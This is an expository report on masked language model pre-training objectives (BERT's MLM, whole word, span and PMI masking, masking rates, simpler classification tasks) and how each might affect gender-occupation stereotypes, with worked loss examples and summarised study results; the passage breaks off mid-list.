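# Pre-training objectives for masked language models and their effect on social bias

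## How masked language models learn, and why the training task could matter for bias

A masked language model is a neural network that learns about language by filling in hidden words. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. These models turn text into numbers that other software uses to find documents, sort messages or pick out names; they do not hold conversations. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) call such models essential even now because they are cheap to run, and developers use them to retrieve documents for chatbots and to filter the training data of much larger systems. However, the methods used to train masked language models still come largely from the BERT era.

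A pre-training objective is the task a model trains on before anyone adapts it to a particular use, together with the loss function that scores it. Filling in hidden words is one such objective. Researchers have proposed many others, mostly to make training more efficient or the resulting models more accurate. The text that models learn from contains stereotypes, and a model that learns which words go together will learn some of those too. Few experiments have directly tested whether a different objective would reduce the stereotypes a model learns, which is a separate question from whether it would make the model work better.

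### Tokens, encoders and the two stages of training

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word is one token, while "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less".

An encoder is a model that reads a whole text at once, in both directions, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT). The vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". BERT's encoder is a Transformer, a stack of layers that each update every token's vector using the vectors of all the others.

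Training has two stages. In pre-training, the encoder learns from a large body of ordinary text, which for BERT was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Nobody has to label this text, because the right answers are already in it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised learning. Fine-tuning then trains the encoder on a particular task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It needs far fewer examples, but they must be labelled.

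Pre-training and fine-tuning each use their own head, a small output layer that turns the encoder's vectors into predictions for one task. Developers normally discard the pre-training head and attach a new one for fine-tuning. The effects of the pre-training objective therefore remain mostly in the encoder, and a stereotype learned only by the discarded head would not carry over to the fine-tuned model.

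### Masked language modelling in BERT

An encoder that reads in both directions takes every word of the text as input, so predicting one of those words would be trivial. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, avoided this problem by hiding some of the words and having the encoder predict them, as in a fill-in-the-blank (cloze) test. They called the task masked language modelling (MLM).

1. Choose 15% of the tokens at random. In a passage of 512 tokens, the longest BERT accepts, that is about 77.
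2. Alter the chosen tokens by the 80/10/10 rule. Each has an 80% chance of giving way to a special mask symbol, a 10% chance of giving way to a random token from the vocabulary, and a 10% chance of staying as it is. If the choice falls on the last word of "my dog is hairy", the model usually receives "my dog is ___", sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence.
3. Run the encoder over the altered text. At each chosen position the head turns the encoder's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
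4. Compare those probabilities with the original tokens, and adjust the model's weights so that the right answers become more probable.

The comparison in the last step uses a loss called cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text and $\theta$ represents the model's weights. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the original token at each chosen position. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token given a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.105 nats, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats.

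The sum covers only the chosen positions, including those where the token was left unchanged. The encoder also computes vectors for the other 85% of tokens, which help with the predictions, but the formula does not score predictions at those positions. It scores each hidden word separately, so if "early" and "worm" are both hidden in "The early bird catches the worm", the score does not account for the connection between them.

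The 80/10/10 rule exists because the mask symbol does not appear after pre-training. If the encoder had to predict words only at mask symbols, it could fail to learn useful vectors for ordinary words. Under the rule, any visible word might be wrong or might be one the model has to predict, so every token needs a usable vector. The evidence that this matters is modest. Devlin and colleagues compared the rule with using the mask symbol every time. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.2% with the rule and 84.3% with the mask symbol every time. The rule did help when they used the encoder's vectors without fine-tuning to pick out names in text, where the score was 94.9 with it and 94.0 without. Researchers have since reported that training on mask symbols alone works well, but the rule is still in use. *AraSSM* (2026), which presents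 a new encoder for Arabic, uses the same 15% selection rate and 80/10/10 split.

### What researchers wanted to change

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) objected in *ELECTRA* that a network trained with MLM learns from only 15% of each text, although it has to process all of it. This is mainly a complaint about the amount of computation required. BERT's training passed over its corpus about 40 times, so any given pronoun was a prediction target roughly six times. Devlin and colleagues found that MLM converged slightly more slowly than a model predicting every word from left to right, but was more accurate almost from the start.

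The mask symbol also causes a problem beyond the mismatch between training and use. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) passed five million tokens through RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, once with 15% of them masked and once intact. They then counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 90% of the variation in the vectors. Intact text generally needed fewer, and the gap was wider in the deeper layers. They interpret this as evidence that the model reserves some of its dimensions for the mask symbol, and that those dimensions go unused when it processes real text.

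The output layer drew a third objection. To produce one probability, the head has to score the whole vocabulary:

$$p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{\exp(e_{x_i}^{\top} h_i)}{\sum_{v \in V}\exp(e_v^{\top} h_i)}$$

where $h_i$ is the encoder's vector at position $i$, $e_v$ is the vector for vocabulary entry $v$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all 30,000 entries. Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*, wondered whether a model needs so large a choice, and designed tasks with between two and 29 possible answers.

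The alternatives are easiest to sort by which part of the recipe they alter.

| Part of the objective | In BERT | In some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens | 15%, at random | Whole words, phrases or names; a higher or lower share; every share from almost none to all |
| Prediction | The original token, out of 30,000 | Its first letter or word type; whether a second model swapped it in |
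| Visible context | Everything not hidden, on both sides | Only the tokens that come before |
| Extra task | Whether one passage followed another in the source | The order of two passages; links between repeated mentions; no extra task |

The rows overlap. Xiao and Zhu point out that ordinary next-word prediction is a special case of masking in which everything to the right is hidden. Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020), in *Which \*BERT?*, make a coarser distinction between objectives that predict tokens from a large vocabulary and objectives that choose among a handful of labels, and they complain that the field has no fair studies of how much each kind contributes. Such studies are difficult partly because a new objective often changes several rows at once. Replaced token detection, in which the model has to spot words swapped in by a second model, changes both the altered text and the question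 about it. If such a model turned out less stereotyped than BERT, either change could be responsible, as could any difference in training data.

### Social bias, and two other things called bias

In this report, social bias means a systematic association of social groups with traits or roles in a model's representations or outputs. Many authors define it by its consequences instead. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as disparate treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, and includes both stereotyping and discrimination. The narrower definition suits a question about pre-training because an encoder that has only been pre-trained has not yet been used in ways that affect people.

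"Bias" also has two technical meanings distinct from social bias. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) explains statistical bias as the difference between a model's prediction and the truth. Reducing it is part of reducing error, but lower statistical bias does not guarantee lower social bias and can come with more of it. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines inductive bias as the built-in assumptions that guide a model towards some solutions over others. No model can learn without such assumptions, and the pre-training objective is one source of them. The question is therefore whether changing a model's inductive bias changes its social bias.

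### The nurse example

Take the sentence "The nurse said ___ was tired", and suppose that in the training corpus the missing word is "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. (The figures are invented.) Suppose too that nothing else in the text gives the nurse's gender away, and that the model divides all its probability between the two pronouns. If it gives "she" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

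$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

A model that treats the pronouns evenly, with $q = 0.5$, has an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that matches the corpus, with $q = 0.8$, has an average loss of 0.500 nats, the lowest that any value of $q$ gives. Training therefore pushes the model away from 50/50 and towards reproducing the corpus's 80/20 association.

The training objective does not reward exaggerating the association. A model that gave "she" 95% would have an average loss of 0.640 nats, nearly as high as a model that gave the two pronouns equal probability, because its loss on each "he" would be about 3 nats. The association also doesn't help when the context settles the matter. If the previous sentence introduced the nurse as Mr Alvarez, "he" is the right guess even if most nurses in the corpus are women. The 80/10/10 rule makes a small difference as well. In the one case in ten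 where a chosen pronoun stays in place, the best strategy is to copy it, and the association is no help.

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) argues that a model can be called biased only relative to a stated reference. The 80/20 model has no bias relative to its corpus, but it is 30 percentage points away from even treatment. It also understates the share of women among American nurses, which is 89.58% according to the labour statistics in *The Birth of Bias* (2022). Under the definition above, the model has a social bias whichever reference is used, because it ties an occupation to a gender. It makes that association because it has learned its training task well.

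Real models seem to pick up such proportions from their data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the genders that an open model, OLMo 7B, gave to people in various occupations with the genders in its pre-training text. It found a strong correlation, although the model produced women somewhat less often than the text did. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested for a causal link. They went back to early checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models, swapped the gendered pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and repeated that stretch of training. Before the swap, the models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. After it, this advantage shrank in both models, for both male and female professions. So the pairing of pronouns and professions in the data is a cause of the bias, though not necessarily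 the only one.

The OLMo models predict the next word, so they are not masked language models. The same arithmetic applies, because their loss is also the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability. Neither study varied the training objective, so neither shows what effect a different objective would have had with the same text.

### Three ways an objective could change bias

There are at least three routes by which another objective might lead to a different result. All of them are hypotheses.

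The new objective may not reward the association. Suppose the model only has to classify a hidden token as a function word, a digit, a punctuation mark or a content word, which is close to one of the tasks that Yamaguchi and colleagues tried. "She" and "he" are both function words, so the right answer is the same for either, and learning that nurses in the corpus are mostly women does not reduce the model's loss. Simplifying the task is not enough to remove the reward, though. Another of their tasks is to predict the first letter of the hidden word. "She" and "he" begin with different letters, so the loss on the nurse sentence is the same as before, 0.500 nats for matching the corpus and 0.693 for an even split.

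Removing the reward for learning an association may not remove the association. Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesized that a deep network will learn which words occur together, such as "cat" and "sat", even from a task that seems to have little to do with co-occurrence. If they are right, a model could also learn to associate "nurse" with "she" as a by-product of learning something else.

A second possibility is that the association still improves predictions but gets less of the network's capacity. A network has a limited number of weights and dimensions, and the objective influences how it uses them. For example, Meng and colleagues found dimensions reserved for the mask symbol. Clark and colleagues suspected that in replaced token detection, if the model that supplies the swapped words is too strong, the main model may have to use many of its parameters to imitate that model instead of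 learning the language. The effect on social bias is hard to predict. A model short of capacity might drop the link between nurses and women, or it might keep that link, which is simple and often useful, and drop the subtler cues that a particular nurse is a man.

The training objective may change only how a stereotyped association shows in the output. A model trained to spot swapped words has no head that chooses between "she" and "he", so a stereotype test built on word probabilities must be adapted for that model or cannot run at all. A low score on an adapted test may be due more to the missing head than to an absence of stereotyping. The association could still be in the encoder's vectors, where a fine-tuned head could use it.

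In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted OLMo 3 to write short life stories of workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. They did this after pre-training and after each of the three later stages that turn the raw model into an assistant. The odds that the model would make the worker a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and finally 3.14 times those of the raw model, but its occupational stereotypes persisted. By analogy, a new pre-training objective might substantially change the overall gender balance of a model's output without removing its stereotypes.

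Experiments could in principle distinguish these possibilities. If the objective no longer rewards the association, and the model has not learned it another way, the association should be weaker in both the encoder's vectors and the output, and should stay weaker after fine-tuning on neutral data. If capacity is the reason, the effect should fade as models get larger. If only the output has changed, a probe should find the association intact in the vectors, and fine-tuning may make it reappear in the output.

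## Changing which tokens are masked and how many

The smallest change to BERT's objective is to hide different tokens while keeping the prediction task the same. BERT chooses tokens individually at random, so the model can often guess a hidden token from its immediate neighbours and ignore the rest of the text. Three alternatives hide groups of tokens. The table applies each one to "The editor in chief wrote about flightless birds", where "flightless" is two tokens. Every version hides three of the nine tokens, a higher share than BERT's 15%, to keep the example short.

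| Scheme | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Random tokens (BERT) | The editor ___ chief wrote ___ flight ___ birds |
| Whole words | The editor in chief ___ about ___ ___ birds |
| Random spans | The editor in ___ ___ ___ flight less birds |
| Associated phrases | The ___ ___ ___ wrote about flight less birds |

### Whole word masking

In the first row, "flight" and "birds" make "less" an easy guess. Whole word masking removes this shortcut by hiding all the tokens of a word together. Google released BERT models trained this way in May 2019, and explained in its release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), that the original task had been too easy for words split into several tokens. The overall masking rate stayed the same, and so did the training data. The large lower-case model improved from 91.0 to 92.8 on SQuAD, a test of finding the answer to a question in a passage, and from 86.05%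 to 87.07% on MNLI. (SQuAD scores here are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.)

In *PMI-Masking*, Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) measured how much harm the shortcut does by making it more common. They cut BERT's vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.08 to 2.06. On a harder version of SQuAD, the score fell from 79.3 to 72.8 with random masking, but only from 79.7 to 77.6 with whole word masking. A smaller vocabulary also means that less text fits into 512 tokens, but this affected both models equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. With the normal vocabulary, the gap was only 0.4 points because BERT splits few words.

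### Span masking and SpanBERT's boundary objective

A word is also easier to predict when the model can see the rest of its phrase. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *SpanBERT* that "Denver" is much easier to predict when the next word is "Broncos". Their model hides runs of consecutive words. For each run, it picks a random length of up to ten words, with shorter lengths more likely, and then a random starting word. It repeats this until it has hidden 15% of the tokens. The average run is 3.8 words long.

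SpanBERT also adds a second task, the span boundary objective. The model has to predict each hidden token from the vectors of the two visible tokens on either side of the run. If the run goes from position $s$ to position $e$, the prediction for token $i$ starts from

$$y_i = f(h_{s-1},\, h_{e+1},\, p_{i-s+1})$$

where $h$ is an encoder vector, $p$ is a learned vector for the token's place in the run, and $f$ is a small two-layer network. In the table's third row, the model would have to predict "wrote" from the vectors for "in" and "flight", plus the information that it wants the second hidden token. The loss for each token is the ordinary MLM loss plus the loss for this prediction. The aim is to make the encoder store a phrase's content at its edges, because many question-answering systems represent a phrase by its first and last tokens.

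Joshi and colleagues compared five masking schemes without the boundary objective. Random spans scored 85.4 on the harder version of SQuAD, ahead of noun phrases (85.0), named entities (84.8), whole words (84.3) and BERT's random tokens (83.8). Random tokens did best on coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing, scoring 77.7 against 76.4 for spans. In a later comparison, adding the boundary objective to span masking raised the coreference score from 76.3 to 79.0 and barely changed the SQuAD score. In these tests, then, SpanBERT's span masking helped with SQuAD and its boundary objective helped with coreference. Coreference is relevant to bias because some tests of gender stereotyping check which person a model links a pronoun to.

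### PMI-Masking

Random spans often cut phrases in half. The example in the table hides "chief" but leaves "editor in" visible, so the shortcut survives. Levine and colleagues' method, PMI-Masking, first makes a list of phrases whose words occur together unusually often, and then hides each phrase as a unit. For two words the measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w_1w_2) = \log\frac{p(w_1w_2)}{p(w_1)\,p(w_2)}$$

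Pointwise mutual information compares how often a pair of words occurs with how often it would occur if the words were independent, so a common pair can score low. In BERT's training text, "book is" appears 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but "boolean algebra" ranks far higher.

Longer phrases need a correction. If the formula simply divides by the probabilities of all the single words, "Kuala Lumpur is" scores well because "Kuala Lumpur" does. Levine and colleagues instead consider every way of cutting a phrase into shorter pieces and keep the lowest score:

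$$\text{PMI}_n(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \min_{\sigma}\,\log\frac{p(w_1 \ldots w_n)}{\prod_{s \in \sigma} p(s)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is one way of cutting the phrase into pieces and $s$ is one of those pieces. Cutting "Kuala Lumpur is" before "is" leaves two nearly unrelated pieces, so its rank among three-word phrases drops from about 43,000th to 1.6 millionth. "Editor in chief" rises from about 210,000th to 33,000th. The final list has 800,000 phrases of two to five words, which cover about half the tokens in the corpus.

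After a million training steps, PMI-Masking scored 81.4 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 80.3 for masking random spans and 79.6 for masking random tokens. It matched the final score of random-span masking in about half the steps. When training continued to 2.4 million steps on the same text, random-span masking nearly caught up, and PMI-Masking's lead widened again only with more data.

The same models ranked in the opposite order at guessing one hidden token in an otherwise intact text, so the best models at this task were not the most useful after fine-tuning. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) was 2.96 for random-token masking, 4.30 for random spans and 21.85 for PMI-Masking.

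### How many tokens to mask

BERT masks 15% of tokens, a compromise between leaving enough context and having enough to predict. In 2022 Wettig, Gao and colleagues showed in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that this rate is not the best for every model. In their quick training recipe, the best rate rose with model size, from 15% at 51 million parameters to 20% at 124 million and 40% at 354 million. Even with 80% of tokens masked, when it could hardly reconstruct the text, the largest model reached 80.8% on MNLI after fine-tuning, compared with 84.2% at 15% masking and 61.5% without pre-training.

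Raising the masking rate hides more context, which makes each prediction harder, but it also gives the model more predictions to learn from. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects. To predict fewer tokens than they masked, they left some masked tokens out of the loss. To predict more, they copied each text and masked different tokens in each copy. Two copies with 20% of the tokens masked give predictions for 40% of the tokens, while the model still sees 80% of the text in each copy.

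| Tokens hidden in each copy | Tokens predicted in total | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9% |

Results improved when the model predicted more tokens and worsened when more of the context was hidden. Raising both together from 20% to 40% gave a slight net improvement. The setting in the bottom row looks best, but it needs eight copies of every text and so about eight times the computation.

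A higher masking rate also has some of the effect of PMI-Masking, because it masks whole phrases more often. If each token has an independent 15% chance of being masked, both words of "Hong Kong" are masked together about 2% of the time, compared with 16% at a 40% rate. Wettig and colleagues found an eightfold increase across all the phrases on a PMI list. When each scheme used its best rate, random masking did about as well as masking spans or PMI phrases, which suggests that part of the earlier advantage of those schemes came from comparing everything at 15%.

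These results came from one pre-training run per setting, and masking 40% of tokens was only about as good as masking 15% when training ran longer or the recipe used more compute. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) tested masking rates from 20% to 50% on models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and found no single rate that was best across tasks and model sizes.

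### Masking what the model finds difficult

A masking scheme can also change during training. In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, Edman and Fraser (2025) gave each token in the vocabulary its own masking probability and lowered it for tokens the model had learned to predict. They developed the method for the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text.

1. Give every vocabulary entry the same starting weight, $p$, which is the overall masking rate.
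2. Train for 200 batches and record how often the model predicts each entry correctly when it is hidden.
3. Turn the record into a score, $s = (\text{correct} + 0.5)/(\text{total} + 1)$.
4. Update the weight by $w_{\text{new}} = 0.2\,w_{\text{old}} + 0.8\,p\,(1-s)$.
5. In each text, rescale the weights so that their average is still $p$, hide tokens accordingly, and return to step 2.

If $p$ is 15% and the model predicts a token correctly 79 times out of 99, the token's score is 0.795 and its weight falls from 15% to about 5.5% before rescaling. A second version replaces accuracy with a score based on the loss, so a correct guess made with low confidence still counts as partly wrong.

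Edman and Fraser averaged three runs of each version. At a constant rate of 15%, the accuracy-based version raised MNLI accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9%. Lowering the overall rate from 40% to 15% during training, without adapting it to individual tokens, raised accuracy more, to 61.8%. Combining the two gave 62.3%. Adapting the rate to individual tokens therefore seems to help a little, at least in small models with little data. The contest's overall score is poor evidence of whether it helps, because a run that had failed due to a wrong batch size scored 45.4, while their working adaptive model scored 38.3 and the organizers' masked baseline scored 38.2. Edman and Fraser also warn against trusting several of the contest's tests.

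The two versions masked very different words. The accuracy-based version masked more adverbs, verbs and numbers and fewer proper nouns, while the loss-based version masked proper nouns more often. Names can indicate gender or ethnicity, so the choice of score could affect how often a model is trained to predict them. Edman and Fraser did not test for social bias.

### What masking could do to stereotypes

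A masking scheme that hides nearby clues may reward a model more often for using a stereotype. In "The nurse picked up her bag and said she was tired," if only "she" is masked, the model can predict it from "her" without relying on a stereotype. If both pronouns are masked, as when a span covers "her bag and said she", the best remaining clue is "nurse".

A higher masking rate could do the same. Suppose "she" is hidden, and the other tokens are hidden independently at rate $m$. The chance that "her" is hidden and "nurse" is visible is $m(1-m)$, which is about 13% at a masking rate of 15%, 24% at 40% and 16% at 80%. At 80%, "nurse" is usually hidden too. This is an inference from a single sentence, not a measurement. In a longer text, the model might instead learn to look further back for a name or a "Mrs", which would make it rely on stereotypes less. Wettig and colleagues did not expect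 simple changes to the masking rate to help with stereotypes, but they did not test this.

Adaptive masking gives each token one weight for the whole corpus, so "she" is equally likely to be masked after "nurse" and after "engineer". Suppose the model finds "she" harder to predict than "he", and the scheme therefore masks "she" at twice the rate of "he". If nurses are "she" 80% of the time in the text, the best estimate of the probability that a masked pronoun is "she" rises to about 89%. If engineers are "she" 20% of the time, it rises to about 33%. The model would predict more women in both jobs, but the odds of "she" would still be 16 times higher for nurses than for engineers, as in the text.

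Tests of factual knowledge provide evidence that masking affects the associations a model learns. In *InforMask*, Sadeq, Xu and McAuley (2022) trained models with different masking schemes on the same text with the same settings, then tested how well they filled in missing facts. Their own scheme generates 30 random maskings of a text and picks the one whose hidden words are most strongly associated with the visible ones. In a sentence about a duel between Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, for example, it would hide "Voldemort" and leave the other names as clues. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always came first, this scheme scored 0.591, compared with 0.549 for random tokens, 0.522 for PMI-Masking and 0.495 for random spans.

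Hiding related words together seems to weaken a model's memory of how they are related. If stereotypes behave like facts, span masking could weaken them, which is the opposite of what the nurse sentence suggests. Both effects could be real, since one concerns words inside the hidden phrase and the other words outside it. The models were also trained for only three passes over the corpus, compared with BERT's 40, and those using span masking learned especially slowly at first.

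McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", which contain no information about gender. The probabilities the models assigned to male and female pronouns still varied with the year and, in similar sentences, with the country. The relationship was strongest in models that McMilin had fine-tuned to predict hidden gendered words from gender-neutral text. Training a model to predict gender without good evidence can therefore make it rely more on weak evidence. However, McMilin did not compare masking schemes in pre-training.

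In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) come closest to a direct test on stereotypes. They continued BERT's pre-training on books with two kinds of masking. In one, the model predicted hidden gendered words without access to the other nouns, so it could not use "nurse" to predict "she". In the other, it predicted hidden nouns without access to the gendered words, so it could not use "she" to predict "nurse". Training therefore did not reward the association in either case.

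They measured the result with a stereotype score, the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50 means no preference. The score fell from 60.6 to 52.3 on test sentences where grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to, and from 53.5 to 50.8 on sentences where this depends on knowledge of the world. A variant with an extra penalty for scoring paired words such as "he" and "she" differently scored 54.0 and 51.5 on the two sets. This variant matched or beat the original BERT on two of three fine-tuning tasks, but its score on judging whether sentences are grammatical dropped from 57.6 to 54.1.

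The experiment shows that a masking-based objective can accompany lower stereotype scores, but it doesn't show that the choice of masked words lowered them. Yarrabelly and colleagues also blocked the model's access to some of the visible words, and they compared their models with the original BERT rather than with a BERT given the same extra training under ordinary masking. Extra training alone might change the scores, since *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that RoBERTa's pronoun probabilities kept changing after its loss had levelled off.

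Stereotype scores can also be hard to compare across models trained with different masking schemes. Many of these scores use pseudo-log-likelihood, which masks one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the original tokens. This is close to the single-blank test on which PMI-Masking had a perplexity of 21.85 and random masking 2.96. Two models could therefore get different stereotype scores partly because one was trained less on single blanks, even if both had learned the same associations.

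## Predicting something simpler than the missing word

With whole word and span masking, the model still has to choose each missing token from the full vocabulary. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained BERT without MLM, using one of five tasks with far fewer possible answers.

### Five simpler tasks

The table shows each task applied to "The nurse said she was tired". In actual pre-training, the tasks alter a smaller share of the text than in this example, 15% of tokens or 20% when shuffled and random words are combined.

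| Task | What the model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | The nurse was she said tired | For every token: moved or original |
| Random words | The nurse said piano was tired | For every token: random or original |
| Shuffled and random words | The nurse was piano said tired | For every token: moved, random or original |
| Token type | The nurse said ___ was tired | For each hidden token: stop word, digit, punctuation mark or content word |
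| First character | The nurse said ___ was tired | For each hidden token: one of 26 letters, a digit, a punctuation mark or anything else |

A random word usually doesn't fit the topic, while a moved word fits the topic and is only in the wrong place. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "was". Yamaguchi and colleagues used a standard list of stop words, which includes the pronouns.

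All five tasks use a cross-entropy loss, as MLM does:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log p_\theta(c_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $c_i$ is the correct class for the token at position $i$, and $S$ is the set of positions included in the loss. In the first three tasks, $S$ covers every token, so the model learns from the whole text. In the last two, it covers only the masked tokens, because the model could get the type or first letter of a visible token directly from the input.

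Yamaguchi and colleagues trained each model for up to five days on the same two graphics processors, using the same 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books. They then fine-tuned each one on SQuAD and on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI. The table gives average GLUE scores for three sizes of model, and SQuAD scores for the largest.

| Task | GLUE, 125 million parameters | GLUE, 52 million | GLUE, 39 million | SQuAD, 125 million |
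|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 77.6 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 84.8 |
| Shuffled words | 71.2 | 77.8 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| Random words | 76.4 | 76.6 | 74.1 | 81.6 |
| Shuffled and random words | 79.2 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Token type | 72.5 | 75.0 | 72.1 | 78.6 |
| First character | 76.7 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 82.0 |

The combined task beat MLM on GLUE at every model size. In the largest model, its lead came from GLUE's smaller datasets, such as one on recognizing paraphrases (87.0 against 81.6). MLM scored higher on MNLI, the largest dataset (80.1 against 78.6). None of these models was fully trained. For comparison, a BERT model trained for 40 passes over its corpus scored 82.1 on GLUE.

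Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that a task should be moderately difficult. Predicting token type was probably too easy, and an even simpler version, in which the model only had to recognize stop words, also did poorly. Detecting shuffled words was probably too hard, and the largest model took a long time to start improving at it. However, they trained that model with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) only a tenth of the one they used for MLM. The two smaller models were trained with half of MLM's learning rate and beat MLM on GLUE, so the largest model's score of 71.2 may be due more to its low learning rate than to the task.

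### Random token substitution and swapped language modelling

In *Effective Pre-Training Objectives for Transformer-based Autoencoders* (2022), Di Liello, Gabburo and Moschitti tested the random-words task, which they call random token substitution, and measured how much time it saves. MLM's output head accounts for about 23 million of the 109 million parameters in their larger model, while a head for yes-or-no predictions has 1,536. Pre-training the larger model took 70 hours instead of 86, a saving of about 19%. The smaller model took 17 hours instead of 31, which corresponds to the saving of "up to 45%" in Di Liello's thesis, *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). The number of arithmetic operations fell by only 4% and 10%, and Di Liello and colleagues attribute the rest of the speed-up to lower memory use.

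Random token substitution was no less accurate than MLM on GLUE, scoring 79.9 against 79.7 in the larger model and 75.4 against 74.1 in the smaller one. But random words soon become too easy to spot. By the end of training, even the small model detected them with an F1 score of 96.3. Di Liello advises against the method for models with more than about 100 million parameters.

A second version makes the replacements harder to find:

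1. Sort the vocabulary into 100 clusters of tokens that occur in similar contexts.
2. Keep a count for every pair of clusters. Add one when the model misses a swap between them, and subtract one when it catches a swap.
3. When replacing a token, favour clusters with high counts for that token's own cluster, then pick a token from the chosen cluster at random.

The harder version scored slightly lower on GLUE in the larger model, at 79.3. In small models trained on longer texts, it was one to three points better than plain random substitution on three datasets where the task is to choose the sentence that answers a question.

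Their third objective, swapped language modelling, keeps MLM's full vocabulary but removes the mask symbol. It replaces 15% of tokens with random ones, and the model must recover the originals. It takes as long as MLM but scored 80.4 on GLUE with the larger model and 75.7 with the smaller. Di Liello and colleagues take this as confirmation that the mask symbol does harm. The evidence is mixed. Swapped language modelling scored slightly below MLM on MNLI (83.3 against 83.6), and Devlin and colleagues had also found that how often the mask symbol was used made almost no difference on that task.

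### How many possible answers a task needs

Predicting a first character is a coarse version of MLM, and many tasks fall between the two. In *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?*, Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) varied the number of possible answers by having models predict the first or last one, two, three, four, five or nine characters of each hidden token. With their tokenizer, predicting one character has 256 possible answers, predicting the first four has about 20,000, and MLM has about 50,000. All models had the same architecture and trained on the same text for 500,000 steps.

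| Prediction | GLUE | SQuAD | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character, 29 classes | 78.2 | 85.6 | 31% |
| First 2 characters | 78.4 | 86.8 | 30% |
| First 4 characters | 79.0 | 87.9 | 18% |
| First 9 characters | 78.9 | 87.4 | 6% |
| Whole token (MLM) | 80.8 | 88.1 | – |

Pre-training tasks with more possible answers generally gave better results, and most of the gain was reached by four characters. On SQuAD, models trained on the simpler tasks did worse mainly because they more often chose the wrong part of the passage. After first-character training, the model's answer had no overlap with the correct one for 8.8% of questions, compared with 6.6% after MLM. On the remaining questions, the two models performed almost equally well.

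The 2023 study concludes that a task needs "at least half of the MLM complexity" to perform comparably. The threshold is lower by its own figures, since predicting the last four characters involves only 35.7% as many classes as MLM. "Comparably" is also generous, because it means matching MLM on at least one of the larger datasets. No character task matched MLM's average GLUE score; the best of them averaged 79.2.

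The number of possible answers cannot explain the whole gap. The average token in this vocabulary has fewer than six characters, so predicting nine characters is nearly the same as predicting the token. The model that predicted nine characters still scored 1.9 points below MLM on GLUE. This difference could come from the output layer or from chance, since each objective had only one pre-training run.

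First-character prediction scored 0.9 points below MLM on GLUE when both models trained for five days, but 2.6 points below when both trained for the same number of steps. Part of its appeal is that it takes less computation, so a model can process more text in the same time.

### What the objectives taught the models about language

A model could score well on GLUE without having learned the same things as BERT. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022) uses probes to look for differences. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's vectors, without changing the model. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property.

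They compared five objectives. Two were linguistically motivated: MLM and the combined shuffled-and-random task. The other three were meant to make little sense to a person:

- **First character**, as before.
- **Character codes.** Add up the numbers that computers use to represent the letters of the hidden token, divide by five, and predict the remainder.
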